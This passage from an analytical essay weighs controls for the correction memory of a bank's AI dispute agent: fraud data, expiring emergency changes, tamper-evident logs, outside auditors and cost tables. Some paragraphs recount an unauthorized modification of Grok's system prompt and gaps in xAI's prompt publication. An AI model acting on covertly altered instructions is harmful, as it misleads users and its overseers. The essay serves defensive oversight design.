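Organisations that carried out surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for those that didn't, and their frauds lasted 8 months instead of 16. The study can't show that the audits caused these differences, and ACFE itself says only that controls are "associated with" lower losses. Of organisations with at least 100 employees, 52% used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also far more likely to have hotlines, fraud training and an internal audit department, any of which could account for part of the difference.

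Better detection can also lower the median without preventing any theft. Suppose two companies each suffer frauds of $20,000, $30,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $400,000. One discovers only the three largest, so its median is $150,000. The other uses surprise audits and finds all five, so its median is $100,000, a third lower, even though staff stole the same amount from both companies.

ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had investigated in the period, and it could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore leans towards large frauds and leaves out undetected ones, which may have lasted much longer than 12 months. The bank also cannot read the 19% as the chance that someone will override its controls, because the study contains no organisations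 where controls held and no fraud took place.

The study also covers only fraud against the employer. It would exclude a manager who approves the false 90-day hotel rule to meet a refund target, because she takes money from customers and saves the bank money. It would also exclude honest mistakes. The figures are therefore more useful for cases like a reviewer paying her friends' false claims than for many other harms a correction can cause.

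### Emergency changes that expire

If the bank allows emergency corrections, it can make each one lapse after 24 hours unless a second person approves it. One emergency correction could then misdirect about $4,000, compared with $120,000 over thirty days.

A manager could get around the limit by re-entering the correction every morning. To prevent this, the software could rerun past disputes and refuse any emergency correction that changes mostly the same decisions as the last one. Comparing the text wouldn't work, because changing one word would make it a new correction. The bank should also count how often each person uses the emergency route. If real emergencies occur about twice a month and one manager declares twenty in a month, somebody should ask why, even if each one looks reasonable.

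Letting suspensions expire can also cause harm. If the manager on call uses the emergency power at 2 a.m. on Saturday to suspend the correction that relaxed the identity check, a 24-hour limit brings the correction back on Sunday while everyone is at home. But if suspensions never expired, one person could permanently remove the sofa correction by suspending it. A better emergency power would send the affected disputes to human staff until a second person decides on the correction. At ten minutes each, 50 disputes a day would take a little over eight hours, about one extra person's shift. This is expensive, but it lets the manager act at once without deciding alone what the rule should be.

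Pausing the assistant won't work in every emergency. When a host machine failed at ByteDance, customers needed a new workaround the same day, and a pause would have left them without one. The bank might need a new rule within hours if its payment network went down. In those cases, the bank has to accept a temporary correction from one person, with a low cap on payments, and check the correction afterwards.

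A review after an emergency change is weak if the reviewer works for the person who made the change. By then the correction has been live, customers have their refunds, and a junior colleague who objects is accusing the boss of abusing an emergency. The reviewer should come from another part of the bank and have a deadline for a written decision. But an executive in charge of both departments can still declare an emergency and then pressure the reviewer, even if the correction is set to expire.

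### A log that the administrator can't rewrite

Anyone who reviews an emergency change needs a reliable record of it. An ordinary log is a file, and an administrator with enough access can edit a file. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by chaining the entries together. If *H* is the function that computes a fingerprint, then the fingerprint of entry *i* is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If an administrator changes the entry for 3 March, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. Anyone who kept a later fingerprint can recompute the chain and see that their copy no longer matches.

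The chain alone doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole log, because he can change the March entry and then recompute every fingerprint that follows. Someone else has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the software sends it to an outside party every hour, he can rewrite at most the past hour of entries undetected. Sending it once a day gives him up to a day, in which the bank adds about 13 corrections. The fingerprint is too short to reveal any customer's details, so the bank can send it out freely.

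Neither measure prevents someone from making a change without logging it. An administrator who edits the memory's database directly, without using the normal software, may leave no entry, and the chain will still look intact. To catch this, the bank needs separate custody, in which one team runs the memory and another keeps the log. The log team replays every entry from the beginning to work out what the memory should contain, then compares the result with the live memory. A correction that appears in the live memory but not in the replay bypassed the log. Separate custody also rules out the arrangement that helped Leeson hide his losses.

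The case of Grokipedia shows why the people who run a system shouldn't also keep its only history, even if nobody is dishonest. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. A language model writes the articles and judges the changes that readers suggest, and each article has a public log of those decisions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, compared the logs with copies that researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had collected earlier. Many edits marked as accepted in the earlier copies were now marked as rejected. In one actress's entry, this was true of nine of ten approved edits, although the article still seemed to contain them.

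The likely cause is mundane, as a mass rewrite of the articles in March seems to have removed the passages that the old edits pointed to, and the software then reclassified the edits with an error message. The effect on an investigator is much the same as if someone had falsified the log. Without the Tow Center's copies, DiResta and Robertson could not have shown that the earlier decisions were different. The bank's merging software could damage the correction history in the same way, for example by marking an approved correction as withdrawn because its text no longer exists as a separate entry.

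An engineer at the memory supplier may still be able to make changes that a tamper-evident log doesn't record, because the supplier's software controls which events are logged. Separate custody reduces that risk if the other team writes its own replay software. It doesn't help against a senior executive who manages both teams and can order one to make a change and the other to ignore the mismatch.

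### What publishing Grok's prompts caught

Publishing the record lets people who don't report to the company's executives see it. After someone bypassed its review process in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company wanted the public to be able to comment on every change.

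xAI did publish prompts, but within two months the published record had proved incomplete. One of the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July told it not to fear offending people who are politically correct. As Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out, that text doesn't appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, criticised xAI for copying prompts to GitHub by hand and suggested that its software publish them automatically whenever they go live. The blogger Gruber (2025) called publication xAI's main argument for trusting the company after the May incident.

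Publishing the prompts was more useful for checking repairs. Later that month xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it had changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. Willison (2025) found the published change, an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Outsiders could therefore read the repair, but they had to trust xAI that the published text was the text in use.

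The promise seems to have lapsed since then. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts. But in September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, showed updates to other projects that month and none to the prompts since 18 November 2025. In between, the company released a new flagship model, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). At least one prompt probably changed during those ten months.

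xAI has still published more than most of its competitors. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic and xAI disclose any system prompts for their deployed models, and Anthropic's published versions leave out the descriptions of the tools its models can use.

An outside reader can also miss a lapse. The 2026 index repeats that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts and, a few lines later, dates the last update to December 2025, about six months before the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence. Outsiders have no way of knowing about unpublished changes. The bank could publish a dated statement every week, even when nothing has changed, so that a missing statement would be a warning.

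For the bank, publication would work very well against the false hotel rule. If its website listed the time limits that the agent applies, a customer or a consumer group could compare "hotels: 90 days" with the 120 days in the policy. Publishing every correction would be a mistake, though, because fraudsters could use a list of merchants whose replies the agent skips to choose where to claim. The bank could publish the corrections that affect what customers are owed and show the rest only to staff, but whoever sorts them could hide a harmful correction from the public by calling it a fraud control. Automatic publication would ensure that nobody forgets to publish an entry, but whoever maintains the filter would have the same power to hide one.

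### People who can report what they see

An employee who handles hotel disputes might notice the 90-day rule long before an auditor samples it. According to ACFE, whistleblowers who reported to a person instead of a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor (32% of such reports). At the bank, that supervisor may have written the rule. The reporting channel therefore has to be outside the team, and staff should be able to report a correction by its identifier without giving their own name.

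Organisations with hotlines had a median loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without, and detected fraud in 12 months instead of 17. These comparisons have the same problem as the ones for surprise audits. ACFE's claim about training looks even weaker. ACFE says that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71% of those who submitted one had been trained. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so trained staff would have supplied about two thirds of the tips even if the training had no effect.

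A good whistleblowing policy won't help much if employees expect the company to punish them for using it. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the signer to criticise the company. Employees may also doubt that a report about an executive will lead anywhere. In ACFE's cases, 12% of owners and executives received no internal punishment, compared with 2% of employees, and organisations dismissed 52% of owners and executives but 75% of employees. Part of that gap must come from owners, who are hard to dismiss from their own companies.

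Somebody also has to read the reports. After Grokipedia's system stopped processing suggested changes in late April 2026, readers kept submitting about 216 a week, and DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 still waiting for a decision. The form still worked, so readers had little reason to suspect that nothing would happen. For each report, the bank should give the employee a reference number and a date by which they will get an answer, and tell them where to go if none comes.

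Whoever receives the reports can still suppress them. If the head of compliance receives them, complaints about the head of compliance need another route, perhaps to the chair of the board's audit committee. Reports also depend on someone noticing the problem. If only one administrator manages and understands the similarity threshold, no colleague can report its misuse.

### An outside party with read access

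The bank could let an outside auditor read the memory, the log and a sample of disputes, but not change anything. She couldn't add a harmful correction herself, and she would have less to fear from the bank's managers because she doesn't work for them. She would also be well placed to hold the hourly fingerprints and receive reports about senior staff. Seeing customers' details would make her an insider too, so the bank should remove names and card numbers wherever she doesn't need them.

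The bank's auditor has to keep her own copies of the log. The Tow Center built its collection from Grokipedia's public feed of editing decisions. That feed worked on 12 January 2026 but returned an error page by 5 March, and researchers could still study the earlier decisions only because someone had saved them. If the auditor reads the log through a connection the bank controls, an administrator can cut it and describe the outage as maintenance. Her contract should require her to report any lost connection to the board as an incident within a day.

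Read access is of little use if the auditor accepts what managers tell her. Barings' outside auditor in Singapore judged the controls satisfactory while Leeson was running both trading and settlement. The bank's auditor should choose which disputes to review, rerun them on a copy of the agent that she controls, and contact some of the customers directly. She would learn more from finding customers whom the agent refused between day 91 and day 120 than from interviewing the head of the dispute team.

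The chief executive remains hard to check because he can usually influence who gets the audit contract and whether the bank renews it. An auditor who expects to lose the work may soften her findings without anyone asking her to. The board could protect her from the chief executive by appointing her for a fixed term and requiring a board vote to dismiss her, as long as it is willing to oppose him. If the board wants fewer refunds as much as he does, she needs the right to report her findings to the bank's regulator.

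## Whether to plan for malice or mistakes, and where to spend review time

An outside auditor with her own copy of the log is worth paying for mainly if the bank fears dishonest staff. If nearly all of its harmful corrections are honest mistakes, the bank might do more good by paying people to follow up customers' complaints instead.

People who expect mistakes point out that reviewers write 400 corrections a month between other tasks, that few of them understand how the software matches a correction to a case, and that most would never steal. People who expect malice reply that counting bad corrections understates the danger from insiders, because a dishonest author picks the merchants and wording that suit her, while a careless author's error could affect any case.

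### What banks have recorded

Nobody seems to publish counts of malice and mistakes in correction memories, but banks have recorded their operational losses for decades. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, sorts these losses into seven event types. One type, internal fraud, covers acts involving at least one insider that are meant to steal or to get around the law or company policy. Another, "execution, delivery and process management" (process errors for short), covers failed transactions and similar mistakes.

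The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) combined loss records from 119 banks. The table covers losses of at least €20,000 and leaves out three smaller or less relevant loss types.

| Event type | Losses a year | Share of losses | Value a year | Share of value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 1,374 | 4.2% | €601 million | 6.1% | €437,000 |
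| External fraud | 8,565 | 26.3% | €780 million | 8.0% | €91,000 |
| Process errors | 9,971 | 30.6% | €2,429 million | 24.9% | €244,000 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 5,915 | 18.2% | €5,123 million | 52.4% | €866,000 |

Process errors outnumbered internal frauds by seven to one and cost four times as much in total, although the average fraud cost nearly twice as much as the average error. The gap was narrower in retail banking, the closest match for a card-dispute team. Retail banks recorded 3,743 process errors a year, which cost €671 million, and 979 internal frauds, which cost €199 million.

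The famous rogue traders are a poor guide to internal fraud in retail banking. Leeson, Rusnak and Kerviel all worked in trading, where the banks recorded 32 internal frauds a year, at an average of €4.5 million each. Those made up about 2% of all internal frauds by number and a quarter by value. The average internal fraud in retail banking cost about €203,000, not much more than the average retail process error, which cost €179,000.

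Newer data also show larger losses from process errors than from internal fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Operational Risk Model* (2025) attributes 14.8% of the value of large US banks' losses from 2000 to 2022 to process errors and 2.3% to internal fraud. ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss data, found that process errors were the costliest type of loss in 2023, at almost €8 billion. ORX's *Global banks report lowest operational risk losses in a decade* (2024) counts 65,411 loss events in 2023, averaging €231,651 each. The total was therefore about €15 billion, and process errors accounted for roughly half of it.

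Losses have fallen since then. Banks lost €13.8 billion in 2024, down from an average of €23.8 billion a year over the previous five years. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* attributes most of the fall to fewer conduct and transaction problems. According to ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), the total reached a five-year low in 2025. ORX publishes the breakdown by event type only in its full report, so it is unclear from the public totals whether internal fraud also fell.

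Surveys of bank staff show a similar pattern. Central Banking's *Risk Management 2026* (2026) names staff error as the largest cause of operational risk at central banks. In the *Risk Assessment Report* (2025) from the EBA, the European Union's banking authority, more commercial banks reported major computer incidents involving a failure or malfunction than incidents involving a malicious act. Even so, 55% of the banks named fraud as a main driver of their operational risk.

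Fraud dominates some counts of loss events, but only when they include fraud by outsiders. At four large UK banks in 2017, internal and external fraud together made up 64% of loss events and 14% of losses, according to *Fraud makes up bulk of UK bank op risk loss events*.

### How far the figures carry over

A bank usually learns of a process error because the books don't balance or a customer complains. A fraudster works to prevent both, so loss records undercount fraud more than they undercount error. Still, for internal frauds to be as common as process errors in retail banking, banks would have to find only about one fraud in four while finding every error. Detection rates could differ that much, but the gap would be very large.

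The time banks take to discover a loss gives limited evidence of the size of this gap. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, studied more than 700,000 loss events at 74 large banks. On average, banks took 299 days to discover an internal fraud, 254 days to discover a process error and 117 days to discover an external fraud. Internal fraud stayed hidden only about six weeks longer than process error, but these averages, like ACFE's, leave out frauds that nobody found.

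Banks can also put a fraud in the wrong category. Suppose a reviewer writes a correction that makes the agent pay her friends' false claims. If investigators catch the friends and never connect them to her, the bank will record external fraud. If they find the correction and she says she misunderstood the policy, the bank may record a process error.

The false 90-day hotel rule fits neither side of the comparison well. It makes the bank break its promise to customers, and a failure of that kind belongs under "clients, products and business practices". That type covers negligent failures towards clients, but also aggressive selling and misuse of confidential information, so its huge losses don't show whether malice or mistakes cost more. They do suggest that the bank should worry about customers it treats wrongly as well as about money it pays out. Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks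 took 566 days on average to discover losses of this type, far longer than for any other type.

Small losses are missing too. At the typical bank in the Basel Committee's exercise, 91% of recorded losses were below €20,000. A bad correction might cause 1,500 losses of $80 each, and each would be too small to count unless someone traced them all to the same entry.

The most serious difference is that the banks in these records already had controls against fraud, such as separate back offices and approval limits, so the recorded frauds are the ones that got past them. A new correction memory may have no such controls, so fraud could be a larger share of its problems than it is elsewhere in the bank.

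Still, fraud is likely to be rare in any one team. The 979 retail frauds average about eight a year per bank, spread over all its retail staff. The dispute team could easily go years without one, while its reviewers make several harmful mistakes a month. The bank should expect most bad corrections to be honest mistakes, but it shouldn't assume good faith when a correction releases money.

### Where the answer changes the design

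Open discussion is the main defense against honest errors. If the software shows each new correction to the whole team, someone who knows that hotel customers have 120 days can object the same morning. Showing the author's name helps because a colleague can ask which case she had in mind. The bank should also let authors withdraw their own mistakes without penalty, because a reviewer who expects a reprimand may leave a bad correction in place.

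Unpredictable checks and separated access matter more against a dishonest reviewer. She can explain away questions in a team discussion, as Kerviel did with control staff, but she can't easily prepare for a surprise audit. If one group writes corrections, another sets the similarity threshold and a third keeps the log, she needs accomplices to hide what she has done.

These aims conflict in places. A conversation between author and checker clears up most honest misunderstandings in a minute, but it also lets a dishonest author persuade the checker to approve a bad correction. The bank could have the checker record a decision before learning who wrote the correction, and let the two talk afterwards. Colleagues and investigators would still benefit from having the author's name on record, but the author's rank couldn't influence the first decision.

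Penalties cause a similar problem. The threat of dismissal may deter fraud, but staff who fear it will hide their errors, and investigators often can't tell fraud from error. One workable rule is to forgive any mistake that the correction's author reports before anyone else raises it, unless she or someone close to her gained from it. A fraudster could still confess to a "mistake" when an audit was about to find it, but the correction would at least stop doing harm that day.

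Separating access helps less with mistakes than with malice, and it can cause mistakes when a supervisor who understands a whole dispute has to pass part of the fix to an administrator who doesn't. If the bank expects mostly mistakes, it might require strict separation only for corrections that release money or relax an identity check, and let the team handle the rest openly.

### Three bad corrections and 67 hours

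A fixed budget makes the bank's choice easier to judge. Suppose the bank has 67 hours of reviewer time a month, enough for ten minutes on each of 400 corrections. We can then compare three ways its memory could go wrong.

- **The shop rule** is deliberate and narrow. It is the earlier correction that skips the merchant's reply for three online shops, so that the author's friends can file false claims.
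- **The travel rule** is mistaken and broad. An honest reviewer applies the false 90-day limit to all travel bookings.
- **The five small rules** are deliberate. A reviewer loosens the evidence needed for refunds in five steps within one month, and each step lets through ten false claims a day.

Assume that each of the three leads to 50 wrong decisions a day, at $80 each. The expected harm is then

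H = p × a × t × h × (1 − u)

where *p* is the chance that the correction passes any check before use, *a* the number of cases it affects a day, *t* the days it stays live, *h* the harm per case and *u* the share that the bank later puts right. With no special control, the shop rule would cost 1 × 50 × 299 × $80 × 0.9, or about $1,076,000.

| Control | How staff spend the 67 hours |
|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Ten minutes on each of the 400 new corrections |
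| Sampling | 100 minutes on each of 40 corrections drawn at random |
| Reversible memory | Following up complaints, then tracing and repairing the decisions affected |
| Limited authority | An hour on each of the 67 corrections that loosen a safeguard and come up for renewal that month |
| Combination | 33 hours checking the 100 new corrections that change a deadline or safeguard, 17 auditing ten of the others, and 17 on complaints and repairs |

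Limited authority also caps the total refunds that depend on a loosened safeguard at $1,000 a day, enough for 12.5 false claims, and makes corrections that loosen a safeguard expire after 90 days. The combination uses the cap but not the expiry dates. Like reversible memory, it also records which corrections the agent used in each decision.

Only the delays of 299 days for internal fraud and 254 days for process errors come from real data. They are averages found by Aldasoro and colleagues, and they apply here when nothing in the control speeds up discovery. ACFE's median of 12 months for occupational fraud is comparable. The time needed to check a correction is an assumption, like every other value without a "measured" or "calculated" label.

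For the shop rule, assume that the bank recovers 10% of the money, or 20% if it has good records.

| Control, shop rule | Stopped before use (assumed) | Days live | Cases a day (assumed) | Put right (assumed) | Expected harm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | 40% | 299 (measured) | 50 | 10% | $646,000 |
| Sampling | 0% | 272 (calculated) | 50 | 10% | $979,000 |
| Reversible memory | 0% | 299 (measured) | 50 | 20% | $957,000 |
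| Limited authority | 0% | 90 (assumed) | 12.5 | 10% | $81,000 |
| Combination | 50% | 299 (measured) | 12.5 | 20% | $120,000 |

Limited authority works best by a wide margin because it has a cap and an expiry date. Reversible memory barely helps, since the friends who received refunds won't complain. The sample of 40 has only a 10% chance of including the shop rule. Assuming the auditor recognises the rule 95% of the time and removes it after an average of 15 days, sampling shortens the rule's expected life by less than a month.

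The travel rule gives almost the opposite result. The bank still holds the money it owes these customers, so we assume it can repay 40% of them without good records and 80% with good records.

| Control, travel rule | Stopped before use (assumed) | Days live | Cases a day (assumed) | Put right (assumed) | Expected harm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | 60% | 254 (measured) | 50 | 40% | $244,000 |
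| Sampling | 0% | 231 (calculated) | 50 | 40% | $555,000 |
| Reversible memory | 0% | 60 (assumed) | 50 | 80% | $48,000 |
| Limited authority | 0% | 254 (measured) | 50 | 40% | $610,000 |
| Combination | 70% | 120 (assumed) | 50 | 80% | $29,000 |

The cap prevents none of this harm because it limits only payments. Storing the 120-day limit outside the memory would have prevented all of it, but somebody would have had to foresee the problem.

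The $48,000 for reversible memory depends on repairs taking little staff time. In 60 days the agent would decide 3,000 disputes wrongly. Reopening 2,400 of them by hand at ten minutes each would take 400 hours, or six months of the review budget, so the software would have to use the log to find the affected customers and repay them in bulk.

We assume that a ten-minute check has a 20% chance of stopping each of the five small rules, and a longer check has a 25% chance. An auditor who draws one of these rules has a 60% chance of recognising it. If they do, they read the author's other work and remove all five.

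| Control, five small rules | Stopped before use (assumed) | Days live | Cases a day (assumed) | Put right (assumed) | Expected harm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | 20% of each | 299 (measured) | 50 | 10% | $861,000 |
| Sampling | 0% | 223 (calculated) | 50 | 10% | $804,000 |
| Reversible memory | 0% | 299 (measured) | 50 | 20% | $957,000 |
| Limited authority | 0% | 90 (assumed) | 12.5 | 10% | $81,000 |
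| Combination | 25% of each | 299 (measured) | 12.5 | 20% | $239,000 |

This is the only case in which sampling beats two-person approval, because finding one of the five rules exposes the rest. Two-person approval could have the same advantage if someone read the author's other recent corrections after each rejection. The chance that all five get through without a rejection is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the expected harm would fall from $861,000 to about $353,000. The bank would need extra review hours, because honest authors have drafts rejected too.

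In the combination, the second check hardly matters for the five small rules. If it stops one, the other four still let through 40 false claims a day, more than enough to use up the cap. The calculation therefore sets *p* to 1.

### When the ranking changes

The best single control depends on what share of bad corrections are honest mistakes. This comparison assumes that every mistake is like the travel rule and every fraud is like the shop rule. If more than about 61% of bad corrections are mistakes, reversible memory costs the least of the four controls. If fewer are, limited authority does. Two-person approval costs the least only in a tiny range around 61%, where all three cost roughly $400,000 per bad correction.

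Of the process errors and internal frauds in the Basel Committee's retail figures, 79% are process errors. With that mix, the average bad correction costs $236,000 under reversible memory, $327,000 under two-person approval, $500,000 under limited authority and $643,000 under sampling. The combination costs $48,000. But if banks find all of their errors and only about 40% of their internal frauds, the true share of errors is 61%, and the average cost is the same under limited authority as under reversible memory. Undercounting fraud could therefore change the bank's choice if it could afford only one control.

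One of the two assumed or borrowed values that matter most is how often a checker stops a bad correction. With the retail mix, two-person approval would do better than reversible memory if checkers stopped at least two thirds of bad corrections, instead of the 60% of mistakes and 40% of frauds assumed here. That seems achievable with a good list of changed disputes. For two-person approval to beat limited authority on the shop rule, or reversible memory on the travel rule, checkers would have to stop more than 92% of bad corrections, which is hard to believe when each review takes ten minutes.

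The comparison also depends on how long a bad correction stays live. Reversible memory looks good partly because complaints expose the travel rule after 60 days. If complaints took more than about 200 days, two-person approval would do better with the retail mix. They may well take that long when customers don't know they have 120 days.

For the shop rule, the combination would beat limited authority if the bank normally found such frauds within about 200 days, rather than the assumed 299. The bank's location could therefore matter, since Aldasoro and colleagues found that the average delay across all types of loss was 146 days in North America and 403 in Western Europe. They also found that banks discovered losses sooner where regulation and supervision were stronger.

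The combination beats reversible memory in all three cases. It also has a lower average cost than limited authority unless a large majority of bad corrections are deliberate. With the shop rule as the typical fraud, limited authority has the lower average cost only if fewer than about 6% of bad corrections are mistakes. With the five small rules, that threshold is about 21%.

That advantage depends on the checker not sharing the author's mistake. If the whole team had learned the 90-day limit on the same course, the checker would stop nothing, and the travel rule would cost $96,000 under the combination. That is twice as much as under reversible memory, where all 67 hours go to complaints and repairs.

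The figures leave out deterrence, so they understate the value of sampling. To match two-person approval on the shop rule, sampling would have to deter about a third of dishonest authors. A 10% sample could do that when the gain is a small favour, but the friends in this example stand to collect up to $4,000 a day, and an author with a share of that might accept the risk. The figures also leave out the harm that controls do to good corrections, such as the one for the bankrupt furniture chain.

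The bank could replace the assumed values with its own, but the audit in the combination would supply them slowly. If 2% of corrections are harmful, ten random readings a month would find two or three harmful ones a year. Planting mistakes would show much sooner how well the checkers catch them. Staff could also record, for every bad correction they remove, how long it was live, how many customers it affected and how much the bank put right. The bank will often have to guess whether a bad correction was deliberate, so it should test its choice of controls against more than one assumed share of fraud.
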